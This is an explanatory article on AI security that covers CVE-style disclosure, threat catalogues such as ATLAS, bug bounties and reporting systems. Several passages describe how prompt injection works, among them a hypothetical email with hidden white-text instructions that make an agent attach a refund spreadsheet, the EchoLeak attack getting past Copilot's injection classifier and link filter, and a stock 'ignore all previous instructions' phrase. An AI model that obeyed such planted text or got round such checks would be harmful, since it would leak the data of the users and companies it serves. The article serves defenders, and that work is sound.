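# From Vulnerability Disclosure to Threat Catalogues in AI Security

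## What is the difference between disclosing a vulnerability and cataloguing an attack technique?

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw in a product to the people who can fix it, then telling the public. Software companies and independent researchers have done this for decades, and since 1999 a public numbering scheme has let them refer to each flaw by a single name. A threat catalogue is a maintained public list of the techniques attackers use, whatever product they target. Since 2020 several organisations have published such catalogues for artificial intelligence, hoping that defenders will use them to prepare for attacks.

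A disclosure record describes one particular flaw, whereas a catalogue entry describes something that attackers do. The disclosure record loses most of its value once everyone has installed the fix, but often no supplier can patch an attack technique. The two practices are easy to confuse because both produce numbered entries in public databases.

### A disclosure, from private report to patch

In coordinated disclosure, the usual form, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier, and the public learns of it once a fix exists or a deadline passes. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The flaw is kept private at first because announcing it before anyone can fix it gives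 attackers an advantage until a fix is available. If a supplier does not answer, or if many suppliers share the same faulty component, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can act as an intermediary.

A flaw in React went through all of this in less than a week. React is a free library for building web pages, first developed at Facebook (now Meta). On 29 November 2025, a researcher named Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. React's server software unpacked incoming data unsafely, so anyone, even without an account, could run their own code on the server by sending it a specially made web request.

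According to the notice from React (2025), Meta's security staff confirmed the report on 30 November. By 1 December the developers had a fix. They checked it with other projects that build on React and with hosting companies, which put temporary protections in place. On 3 December React released the fix and announced the flaw as CVE-2025-55182, with the highest possible severity score, 10.0. It told users to upgrade immediately and held back further technical details until the rollout was complete.

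Everyone who ran React on a server then had very little time to patch. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, wrote that working attack code began to circulate about 30 hours after publication. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *React security advisory (AV25-804)* (2025) noted reports of real attacks on 4 December. A day later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. CISA first gave federal agencies until 26 December to patch, then, as The Record reported, moved the deadline two weeks earlier. Users had about one day between the announcement and the first reported attacks, compared with the four days the supplier had to prepare in private.

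### What the public records contain

The identifier in that story came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The programme gives each publicly known vulnerability a number and a short public record, so that suppliers, customers and makers of scanning software can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. It does not repair flaws or require anyone to follow a particular disclosure policy. The programme authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign the numbers. Many CNAs are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. For example, NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) lists Facebook, Inc. as the source of the React record.

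The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. The record should also list the versions that contain the fix. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, has the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether someone else should assign one. A CNA may not base its decision solely on the kind of technology involved, a rule that explicitly covers artificial intelligence.

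The same rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading something, changing it or knocking it out of service. A weakness is a general type of mistake that programmers repeat in different products. The fault in React 19.0, for example, is a vulnerability that is an instance of a known weakness, unpacking untrusted data without enough care. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a separate numbered list of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and CVE records usually refer to it.

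CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a much smaller selection from the CVE records. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence shows that someone has exploited it, and those affected have a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even those against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning for the flaw or publishing code that shows an attack is possible does not count.

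This makes KEV a somewhat broader list than its name suggests. On 26 October 2026, CISA added two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and gave agencies three days to deal with them. But the security company CrowdStrike had reported on 23 October that it had seen probing and unsuccessful attempts but no successful attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. A KEV listing also no longer determines the federal deadline by itself. Under a directive CISA (2026) issued in June, agencies also consider whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control a successful attack would give them.

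ATT&CK, which MITRE also maintains, records how attackers behave. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to exercises on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. The teams needed a common vocabulary for what intruders do. MITRE released ATT&CK in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. By October 2026, the part that covers company networks had grown to 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

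A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a general way of reaching it. For example, intruders who want to keep access to a network after its machines restart are pursuing the tactic of persistence, and scheduling a task that relaunches their program is one technique for it. ATT&CK also records procedures, which are the exact ways particular groups have carried out a technique.

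Some attack techniques don't exploit a vulnerability. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is using the technique that ATT&CK lists as Valid Accounts, and the login software may be working as intended. If so, it has no flaw that a supplier could patch or a CNA could assign a CVE ID to. Defenders can instead look for unusual logins or make stolen passwords less useful.

### Four terms from AI security

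An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions, such as sending email or running code. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user or operator. The attacker may type the instructions directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant them in a web page or message that the model will read later. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model misjudge it.

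Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions and the outsider's text reach the model together, as text. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for this weakness, notes that the model often cannot tell which of them is malicious. Its example is a small program that explains the difference between two CWE numbers. When someone enters a number followed by a request to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, the model writes the poem. This case is easy to fix because the program can reject any input that does not look like a CWE number. An email has no such fixed form, and a filter cannot reject every message that contains a request, because customers normally write to make requests.

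### One hostile email, three records

Suppose a parcel company answers customer emails with a fictional AI agent called DeskHelp. It reads each email, searches the company's shared folder for anything relevant and sends a reply, attaching files where they seem useful. An attacker writes to ask about a late parcel. Below the question, in white text on a white background, the attacker adds an instruction to find the spreadsheet of customer refunds and attach it to the reply. A human reader would see only the question, but the model receives both parts as text, follows the instruction and sends the spreadsheet to the attacker without anyone at the company clicking on anything.

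Suppose also that a researcher finds the same flaw and reports it. The supplier changes DeskHelp so that it can attach only files from the sender's own case, and releases the change as version 3.3. The episode could then appear in three public records.

| Record | What it would contain | What a defender does with it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | DeskHelp 3.0 to 3.2 lets an outsider obtain stored files by email; version 3.3 contains the fix | Checks whether the company runs DeskHelp and, if so, upgrades |
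| Weakness type | The product builds a model's prompt from outside text without keeping that text apart from the developer's instructions | If it builds software, looks for the same mistake in its own products and redesigns them |
| Technique | The attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read | Lists every assistant that reads outside text, limits what each can open and send, tests them with hostile messages and watches their logs |

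The CVE record is the easiest to act on. In a real example from GCVE's *CWE-1427*, prompt injection allowed an attacker to extract the contents of a private discussion from GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code. The record lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, with similar ranges for two later series, so an administrator only has to compare version numbers and upgrade. The DeskHelp record is much less useful to a company that uses a rival product, even if the same email would work against that product.

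If DeskHelp had run only on its supplier's servers, customers would have had nothing to upgrade. This happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that closely resembles the invented case. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single crafted email could bypass several of Microsoft's protections and extract data from a victim's organisation. Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025, and Information Security Buzz reported that users did not need to do anything. The public record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, followed on 11 June. It has a dash in place of the version number and a tag that marks the product as exclusively hosted. For customers, the record is a notice about a flaw that has already been fixed.

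Choosing the weakness type takes more judgement than the table suggests. MITRE cautions in CWE-1427 that indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from a third party, may belong under a different entry, and Microsoft filed the Copilot flaw under a much older and broader entry for injection in general. DeskHelp arguably has a second weakness, because nothing checked the reply before it went out. MITRE lists failure to validate the output of generative AI separately, as CWE-1426. The choice matters to developers because CWE-1427 directs them to what goes into the model and CWE-1426 to what comes out.

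A defender would look up the technique in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques against AI systems, which is modelled on ATT&CK. ATLAS lists prompt injection under the execution tactic, according to the cross-reference table in *Prompt Injection*. Getting the spreadsheet out of the company serves another tactic, exfiltration, so a full account of this email would need more than one technique.

The technique entry applies to DeskHelp, its rivals and products that do not exist yet. Because the entry is so broad, the defender has no clear point at which the work is finished. The next attacker may put the instruction in a PDF or a calendar invitation instead of white text. Strom and colleagues describe the same difficulty in conventional networks. Intruders often run ipconfig, a standard Windows program, to learn how a network is set up, but a defender who watches only for ipconfig will miss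 an intruder who gets the same details through another built-in command. Honest administrators also run ipconfig, so an alarm at every use would be excessive. Strom and colleagues therefore call it unrealistic to cover every technique and say that ATT&CK is not a checklist.

### Two senses of "proactive"

According to MITRE (2023), the purpose of ATLAS is to increase awareness of threats to AI systems and readiness for them. Such preparation is often called "proactive", which can mean either that a defender prepared before anyone used an attack technique against them, or that the catalogue listed the technique before anyone had used it in a real attack.

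Suppose thieves trick one company's assistant in March, a catalogue describes the technique in April, the parcel company restricts DeskHelp in May, and the hostile email arrives in June. The parcel company acted before its attacker did, but the catalogue entry came too late to help the company robbed in March. To be ahead of the thieves, the catalogue would have needed an entry before March, perhaps because a researcher had shown in a laboratory that the trick works. Even then, the entry would protect only those who read it and acted in time.

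ATT&CK is designed for the weaker sense, since it documents what attackers are already known to do. KEV also fits the weaker sense, because CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has at least tried to exploit it. ATLAS could in principle serve the stronger sense, because MITRE draws its entries from both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, specialists who test a system by attacking it with permission.

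Disclosure can be proactive. Davidson reported the React flaw five days before the first reports of attacks, and anyone who upgraded on 3 December was ahead of those attacks in both senses. Later sections test whether the AI catalogues have done as well in each sense.

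## Why does vulnerability disclosure fit AI systems badly, and how has it been adapted?

The React disclosure ran smoothly because it met conditions that software engineers usually take for granted. Meta's staff could check the report, and nobody disputed that letting strangers run code on a server was a fault. One group of developers maintained the code, and users could install a new version that removed the fault. AI systems often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

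### Where the procedure breaks down

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a forbidden answer once and a refusal the next time. A supplier that tries a reported prompt twice and gets two refusals may close the case. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies. They found lack of reproducibility cited five times as a reason for rejecting reports about AI systems, including in Meta's exclusion of behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

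According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), to repair a problem developers need to know the model's version and mode and how the user reached it. But most reporting forms have a set field only for the model's name. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

Even a report that the supplier can reproduce may cover only a small part of the problem. In *Position*, a paper on the gap between AI security and established disclosure, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out that attackers often alter data, such as an image or a prompt. There may be dozens or even hundreds of methods for finding a harmful alteration, so a supplier who blocks the reported method hasn't necessarily blocked the others.

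It is also hard to say which bad behaviour counts as a flaw. A chatbot that invents a court case fails its user, but no attacker has gained anything, and the CVE Program's rules advise against calling something a vulnerability if it has no security impact. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, is harder to classify. Piao and colleagues report that Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reason would not apply to the flaw in DeskHelp, the invented parcel company's assistant, because the instructions came from one person and the files belonged to another.

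The CVE rules advise CNAs not to count bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault of its own. By that standard, wording an email so that it gets past a prompt-injection filter would not normally qualify, but making the assistant send out a customer's files would. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of AI failures, has for now stopped deciding which submissions are vulnerabilities. It files every new one as a "report" because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

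The React flaw was in code that one team maintained, whereas a single attack may work on many models that share no code. Bieringer and colleagues say that virtually all models have potential vulnerabilities of the known kinds, so there is little point in recording this for each model. They would rather collect evidence of which vulnerabilities attackers exploit.

CVE numbering doesn't handle prompt injection neatly. Products should get separate CVE numbers unless they share the same faulty code. When products become vulnerable by using someone else's product, each gets its own number if there is a safe way to use that product, and they all share one number if there isn't. For prompt injection, the count therefore depends on whether a developer can ever safely let a language model read strangers' messages, which is still an open question. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that is unsure should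 number each product separately, and GitLab and Copilot do have separate records.

Anyone who finds a flaw shared by several AI systems has to report it to many developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Reporting to every developer may not achieve much either. Piao and colleagues note that Boucher and colleagues had earlier told several companies that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their language software. Boucher and colleagues received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

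In ordinary software, a developer can usually find the faulty lines and change them. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and there is rarely a single weight to correct. The developer has to retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what it can do. Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers have found defences for large models hard to evaluate, and that a new defence often leads to a new attack that gets round it. The flaw may come from polluted training data, weights reused from another model or ordinary code, and it may be impossible to prove which. Outsiders often can't help, because the company keeps the model and the data secret.

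If no fix is coming, a researcher who has reported a flaw privately must either stay silent indefinitely or publish an attack that still works. Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets" instead. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, giving developers time to restrict access to their systems and a large set of examples for hardening the next version. This should cost less than handling reports one at a time. But a batch would also give attackers inputs to try on any model whose developer had fallen behind.

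Finally, many AI products, like Copilot, run only on the supplier's servers. Customers don't have to rush to install patches, but flaws can go unrecorded because the supplier can fix them without telling anyone. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should disclose a flaw and give it a number if it could cause significant harm or if other people need to act. Suppliers can disagree about what could cause significant harm, and other people seldom need to act when a hosted service has a flaw.

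### Can a model have a CVE?

The CVE Program has discussed AI vulnerabilities since at least August 2023, when speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft briefed its board on them (CVE Program, 2023). CISA suggested that AI engineers track flaws in models with something like the CVE system. StackAware objected in a podcast episode, *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, that CVE records already create a lot of noise and that AI systems do not behave the same way every time.

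NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues more fully against assigning CVEs to models. A model is a file of weights that does nothing until a software library, called a framework, loads it and an application sends it inputs. NVIDIA sorts the CVEs that people propose for models into three groups. Some describe faults in the surrounding software. Others describe tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would rather handle by checking where files come from. The rest describe statistical behaviour common to all models, such as memorising training data. NVIDIA compares this last group to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that let an outsider send it.

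On this view, a CVE for a model makes sense only if the model fails at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and the problem is specific to that model. Otherwise, users would learn from the CVE only that their model, like every other, is vulnerable to a known type of attack.

This argument is convincing for many so-called attacks on models. Some model files can carry hidden code that runs when a framework opens them. Converting the file to a safer format removes the danger, so it is reasonable to assign a CVE identifier to the framework's fault and not to the model. NVIDIA allows an exception for models with a backdoor, where someone has poisoned the training data so that a secret trigger changes the model's behaviour, because users can look for the compromised weights file and delete it. The CVE rules likewise let a CNA treat a product with a backdoor as vulnerable.

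NVIDIA's argument is weaker where it relies on the purpose of the CVE system. It describes CVEs as a way to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, but the current rules direct CNAs to assign a number whether or not a fix is available. The rules also define a vulnerability to include behaviour that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A model's behaviour could qualify if its developer had promised, for example, that the model would never reveal another customer's data.

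The best practical reason for numbering models is that people reuse them. Bieringer and colleagues mention Llama, a family of models with downloadable weights, which other developers have adapted for medical use. If the original weights have a flaw, every adapted version may inherit it, and under NVIDIA's approach each application developer would have to discover the flaw alone. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* adds that attacks on models may stay hidden for long periods, because they target data and algorithms, while conventional security tools are designed for software that follows fixed rules. These are reasons to track models, but not necessarily through CVE. Bieringer and colleagues want exact version identifiers for reused models and data, and an independent body to oversee a reporting scheme designed for AI.

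The programme's position is close to NVIDIA's, although under its rules a CNA cannot refuse a number just because a product uses AI. In October 2025 a working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should have CVE numbers, which focused largely on prompt injection. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Prompt injection can therefore qualify when it breaks the security of a particular product, as it did in Copilot. Under the rules, a CNA that can't decide after a reasonable effort is to assign a number, so that people can at least discuss the issue under one name.

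OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, published a narrower policy the following month. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and directs people to separate channels for them. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its servers. If EchoLeak had been in ChatGPT, OpenAI might well have repaired it without creating a CVE record. A supervising organisation could still have another CNA assign a number to a public flaw, though.

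### How many CVE records concern AI?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to find out how much of this reaches the public list. The study covered about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, too many for one person to read, so Maugeri used a group of AI agents to classify them. One part of the system proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice. The categories were "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" for conventional flaws in the software behind AI, and "Adversarial AI" for flaws that involve attacks on AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial records to a taxonomy of such attacks from NIST, the US standards institute.

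About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Of these, some 1,340 were conventional supply-chain flaws and about 670 were adversarial. The adversarial records became more common from 2024, though some of NIST's attack types hardly appeared. This fits NVIDIA's claim that most of the trouble is in surrounding software, but doesn't prove it, because if suppliers refuse to assign CVE numbers to problems in model behaviour, few of those problems will appear in a study of numbered flaws. Maugeri recommends looking beyond the CVE list, for example to suppliers' full advisories, because the records contain too little detail.

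Other counts of AI vulnerabilities differ widely, depending on who is counting and what they include. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri's estimate for the whole period. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 19 records under the weakness type for prompt injection, the latest from October 2026. This certainly undercounts prompt-injection flaws, since Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a different type.

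### What the EchoLeak fix left open

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, built the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attack's hostile email did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then read the email alongside the company's files and followed the email's instructions. Reddy and Gujral describe three protections that failed to stop the attack: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limits where content can load from.

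Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished them in May, about four months after the report. The company found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Suppliers and databases sometimes disagree about how serious such a flaw is. Microsoft scored this one 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

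This disclosure succeeded, although the repair took far longer than React's. But the fix blocked only one attack path in one product, and the general method still worked elsewhere. In June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, researchers reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that can read a user's email and browse the web. Invisible instructions in an email could make it find private information and send it to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and again there was no evidence of real victims.

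*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Copilot that predates EchoLeak. A researcher found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That attack also started with an email and sent data from the victim's inbox outside the company, but the victim had to click a link. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI product in use. Given the earlier flaw, and because EchoLeak has no known victims, it is safer to say that EchoLeak showed the theft could happen without a click.

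Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. This probably helps, but it makes the assistant less useful to people who want it to summarise their mail. Reddy and Gujral recommend other defences, such as separating outside text from internal files and checking answers before anyone sees them. They worked from published accounts and did not test these defences, so their advice is plausible but unproven.

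### Bug bounties for AI

Despite the poor fit, companies have extended their disclosure programmes to AI. The earliest change Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor explicitly excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Asana, a work-management software company, began accepting reports of prompt injection in June 2020. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025.

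By then, 40% of the 264 companies offered rewards for reporting flaws, but 36% had no public way to report one. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies, though about half of the companies that build models did. The policies vary a good deal in what they accept.

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
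| Copying a model through its answers or stealing its weights | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept reports of problems that resemble conventional security flaws, and almost as willing to accept reports of problems that threaten their own intellectual property. Some companies that exclude a category of problem make exceptions. For instance, one policy accepts certain reports only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. A few companies run a separate channel for AI problems. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to promise researchers some legal protection, with 67% doing so compared with 18% of other policies.

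The size of the rewards suggests that companies take the accepted reports seriously. Of 33 programmes that publish their rewards for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine generally pay more and four pay less. None of the 33 pays more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, which bounties often exclude. This is a fair criticism of the policies if they are meant to reduce every kind of harm. It is weaker evidence about security, because journalists, researchers and users submit the entries, and they are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen file.

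### One report for many developers

Several researchers have proposed widening disclosure to cover any serious flaw in an AI system, not only security breaches. Under one proposal, developers would state what a model is for in its model card, a public description of the model, so that outsiders could compare its behaviour with that purpose. Others have called for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and relays to pass reports along the supply chain.

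Longpre and colleagues turned some of these ideas into a working system, FLARE-AI, which they published in June 2026. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI problems. The number of fields to fill in ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's form for ATLAS. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Even experienced AI researchers often did not know the forms existed or which one to use.

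FLARE-AI accepts flaws of any kind and sorts them by first asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Other reports have six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the answers. The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests who should receive it. The reporter can just download the report, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

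This makes it easier to report flaws that many models share, because one person no longer has to fill in a different form for every company. The system also borrows from the threat catalogues by basing its flaw types partly on lists of AI risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. A person reporting one flaw in one product can therefore describe it in the same terms that defenders use for the general problem.

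It is unknown whether this approach leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team fixed the confusing terms and missing options that these sessions revealed, but the sessions could not show how developers would respond. Sending a report of an unrepaired flaw to more recipients also makes a leak more likely, and a better-organised report won't give developers a fix for a jailbreak they don't know how to repair.

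### Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software

In 2026 the disclosure system came under a different strain, as AI models became very good at finding vulnerabilities and people began reporting them in huge numbers. The vulnerabilities were mostly in ordinary software, which CVE was designed to cover, so the difficulty was their quantity. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing. Several were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers.

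The CVE list was growing quickly even before Mythos. It gained 48,171 records in 2025 and another 18,247 by mid-April 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who tracks these figures, forecast about 70,000 records for 2026.

According to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026), GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers that year by early August, which a GitHub employee believed to be a record for any CNA. CISA was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. In the first four months of the year, GitHub saw a stream of inaccurate AI-written reports. After that, most reports were valid, but the inaccurate ones had become so convincing that maintainers sometimes found it quicker to "fix" the supposed flaw than to prove that it did not exist.

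The CVE Program (2026) held an online conference on the subject on 30 July, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants had seen reports increase tenfold or more. They described duplicates, false alarms, exaggerated severity scores and burnout among the people who had to check everything. Volunteers who maintain free software struggled particularly, because they have few resources and many companies depend on their work. AI also helped with some of the work, such as drafting CVE records and reproducing reported flaws. At Capital One, a bank, about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no changes from the engineers who reviewed them. The organisers treated their survey as a trial run, and the people most affected were probably the most likely to attend, so the answers are more useful as examples of the problem than as a measure of its size.

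Despite that forecast, Gamblin told the conference that a rising count was not a catastrophe. CVE exists to name flaws, and only a small fraction of them need urgent action. That is true for a company deciding what to patch first, but a maintainer has to read a report before knowing whether it is urgent. The programme's leaders disagreed about the outlook in August. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs vulnerability coordination at CISA, expected the programme to find a way to grow, while Katie Noble, a board member, did not think it could keep up.

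One response was to let the AI companies number some of the flaws themselves. In the summer of 2026, the programme made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for flaws that their models find in certain software. OpenAI could already number flaws in its own products, so this role is an additional one. Under the terms in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the pilot lasts six months and ends with a formal review, after which the programme may extend, change or stop it.

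Under these terms, a person must validate each finding, and the company must provide evidence that others can reproduce. The company may not assign a number to a flaw if the product's supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA first. When it contacts a supplier that is not a CNA, it must explain that the supplier can choose who assigns the number. If no other CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company may assign the number and publish the record itself.

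The 72 hours determine who names the flaw, and the terms set no minimum time for repairing it. They require the company to notify suppliers before making a flaw public and to follow a documented disclosure process for all but minor flaws. The company must also check for duplicates and leave out flaws with no real security relevance. Where feasible, it should propose a fix, unless the supplier has said it doesn't want one. This moves some of the checking from the people who receive reports to the companies whose models produce them. The supplier still has to review the fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Several speakers at the July conference said they most needed more people and money for this work.

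## Who built the catalogues of attacks on AI, and why?

Academic researchers worked out the basic attacks on machine learning years before anyone catalogued them for defenders. As Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017), the early work was on spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a filter without making it much harder to read. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues divided attacks into those on a model's training and those on the finished model. The subject became popular after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues fooled image-recognition systems with changes too small for people to see.

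Spammers also adapted, and in 2005 they began putting their text inside images, where filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracted the text, so spammers covered the images with random noise. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, and point out that reacting can't stop an attack nobody has seen before. They wanted designers to work out the likely attacks, try them on their own systems and add defences before release. By 2019, a company had to keep up with a great many papers to know what the likely attacks were.

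### Microsoft's list and its interviews

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard noted that researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks in two years. To make the subject easier to follow, they condensed it into a table of 11 kinds of attack and six kinds of accidental failure. They revised the table after trying it out with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments.

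The developers and lawyers who tried the table often equated the attacks with familiar ones, such as data theft. This can be misleading, because seven of the 11 attacks do not require breaking into anything. For example, researchers copied a credit-risk model in less than ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries that any customer could have sent. Microsoft used the table to change its own practice, requiring its engineers to work out the threats to a machine-learning system before deploying it.

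Microsoft also interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that all 28 considered the security of their AI important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on it and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was far more worried about targeted phishing emails and malware.

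Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. The paper also gives this figure as 25 of 28, perhaps by adding the three government bodies that did not answer properly. Microsoft later publicised the 25 of 28 figure. Ten organisations said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, while only two chose adversarial examples, despite the academic attention these had received since 2014.

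The sample was small and left out startups. It consisted mostly of organisations in fields such as security, health care and government, which probably think about attacks more than others do. Microsoft also had an interest in finding demand for guidance it was preparing to publish. But Boenisch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), they interviewed 72 people and found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because practitioners gave priority to making the system work.

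Kumar, Nyström and colleagues proposed a searchable collection of attacks on AI, preferably as an extension of MITRE's ATT&CK. Researchers who published a new attack would register it there, so that analysts could see attacks on AI alongside other kinds.

### The threat matrix of October 2020

Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix that October. MITRE lists 11 other participating organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and the universities of Toronto and Cardiff. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) justified the project by citing the company's survey and a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, though it gave no count. It also mentioned that the first CVE for a machine-learning component in a commercial product appeared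 in 2020.

MITRE's own staff were more restrained. Charles Clancy, then its chief futurist, thought people often overstated the risks of AI and recalled a power industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries. He argued for MITRE's involvement because companies would share details of real attacks only with a neutral party that could keep some of them private. His colleague Mikel Rodriguez wanted the matrix based on real incidents because he thought analysts would make no progress by trying to imagine every possible problem.

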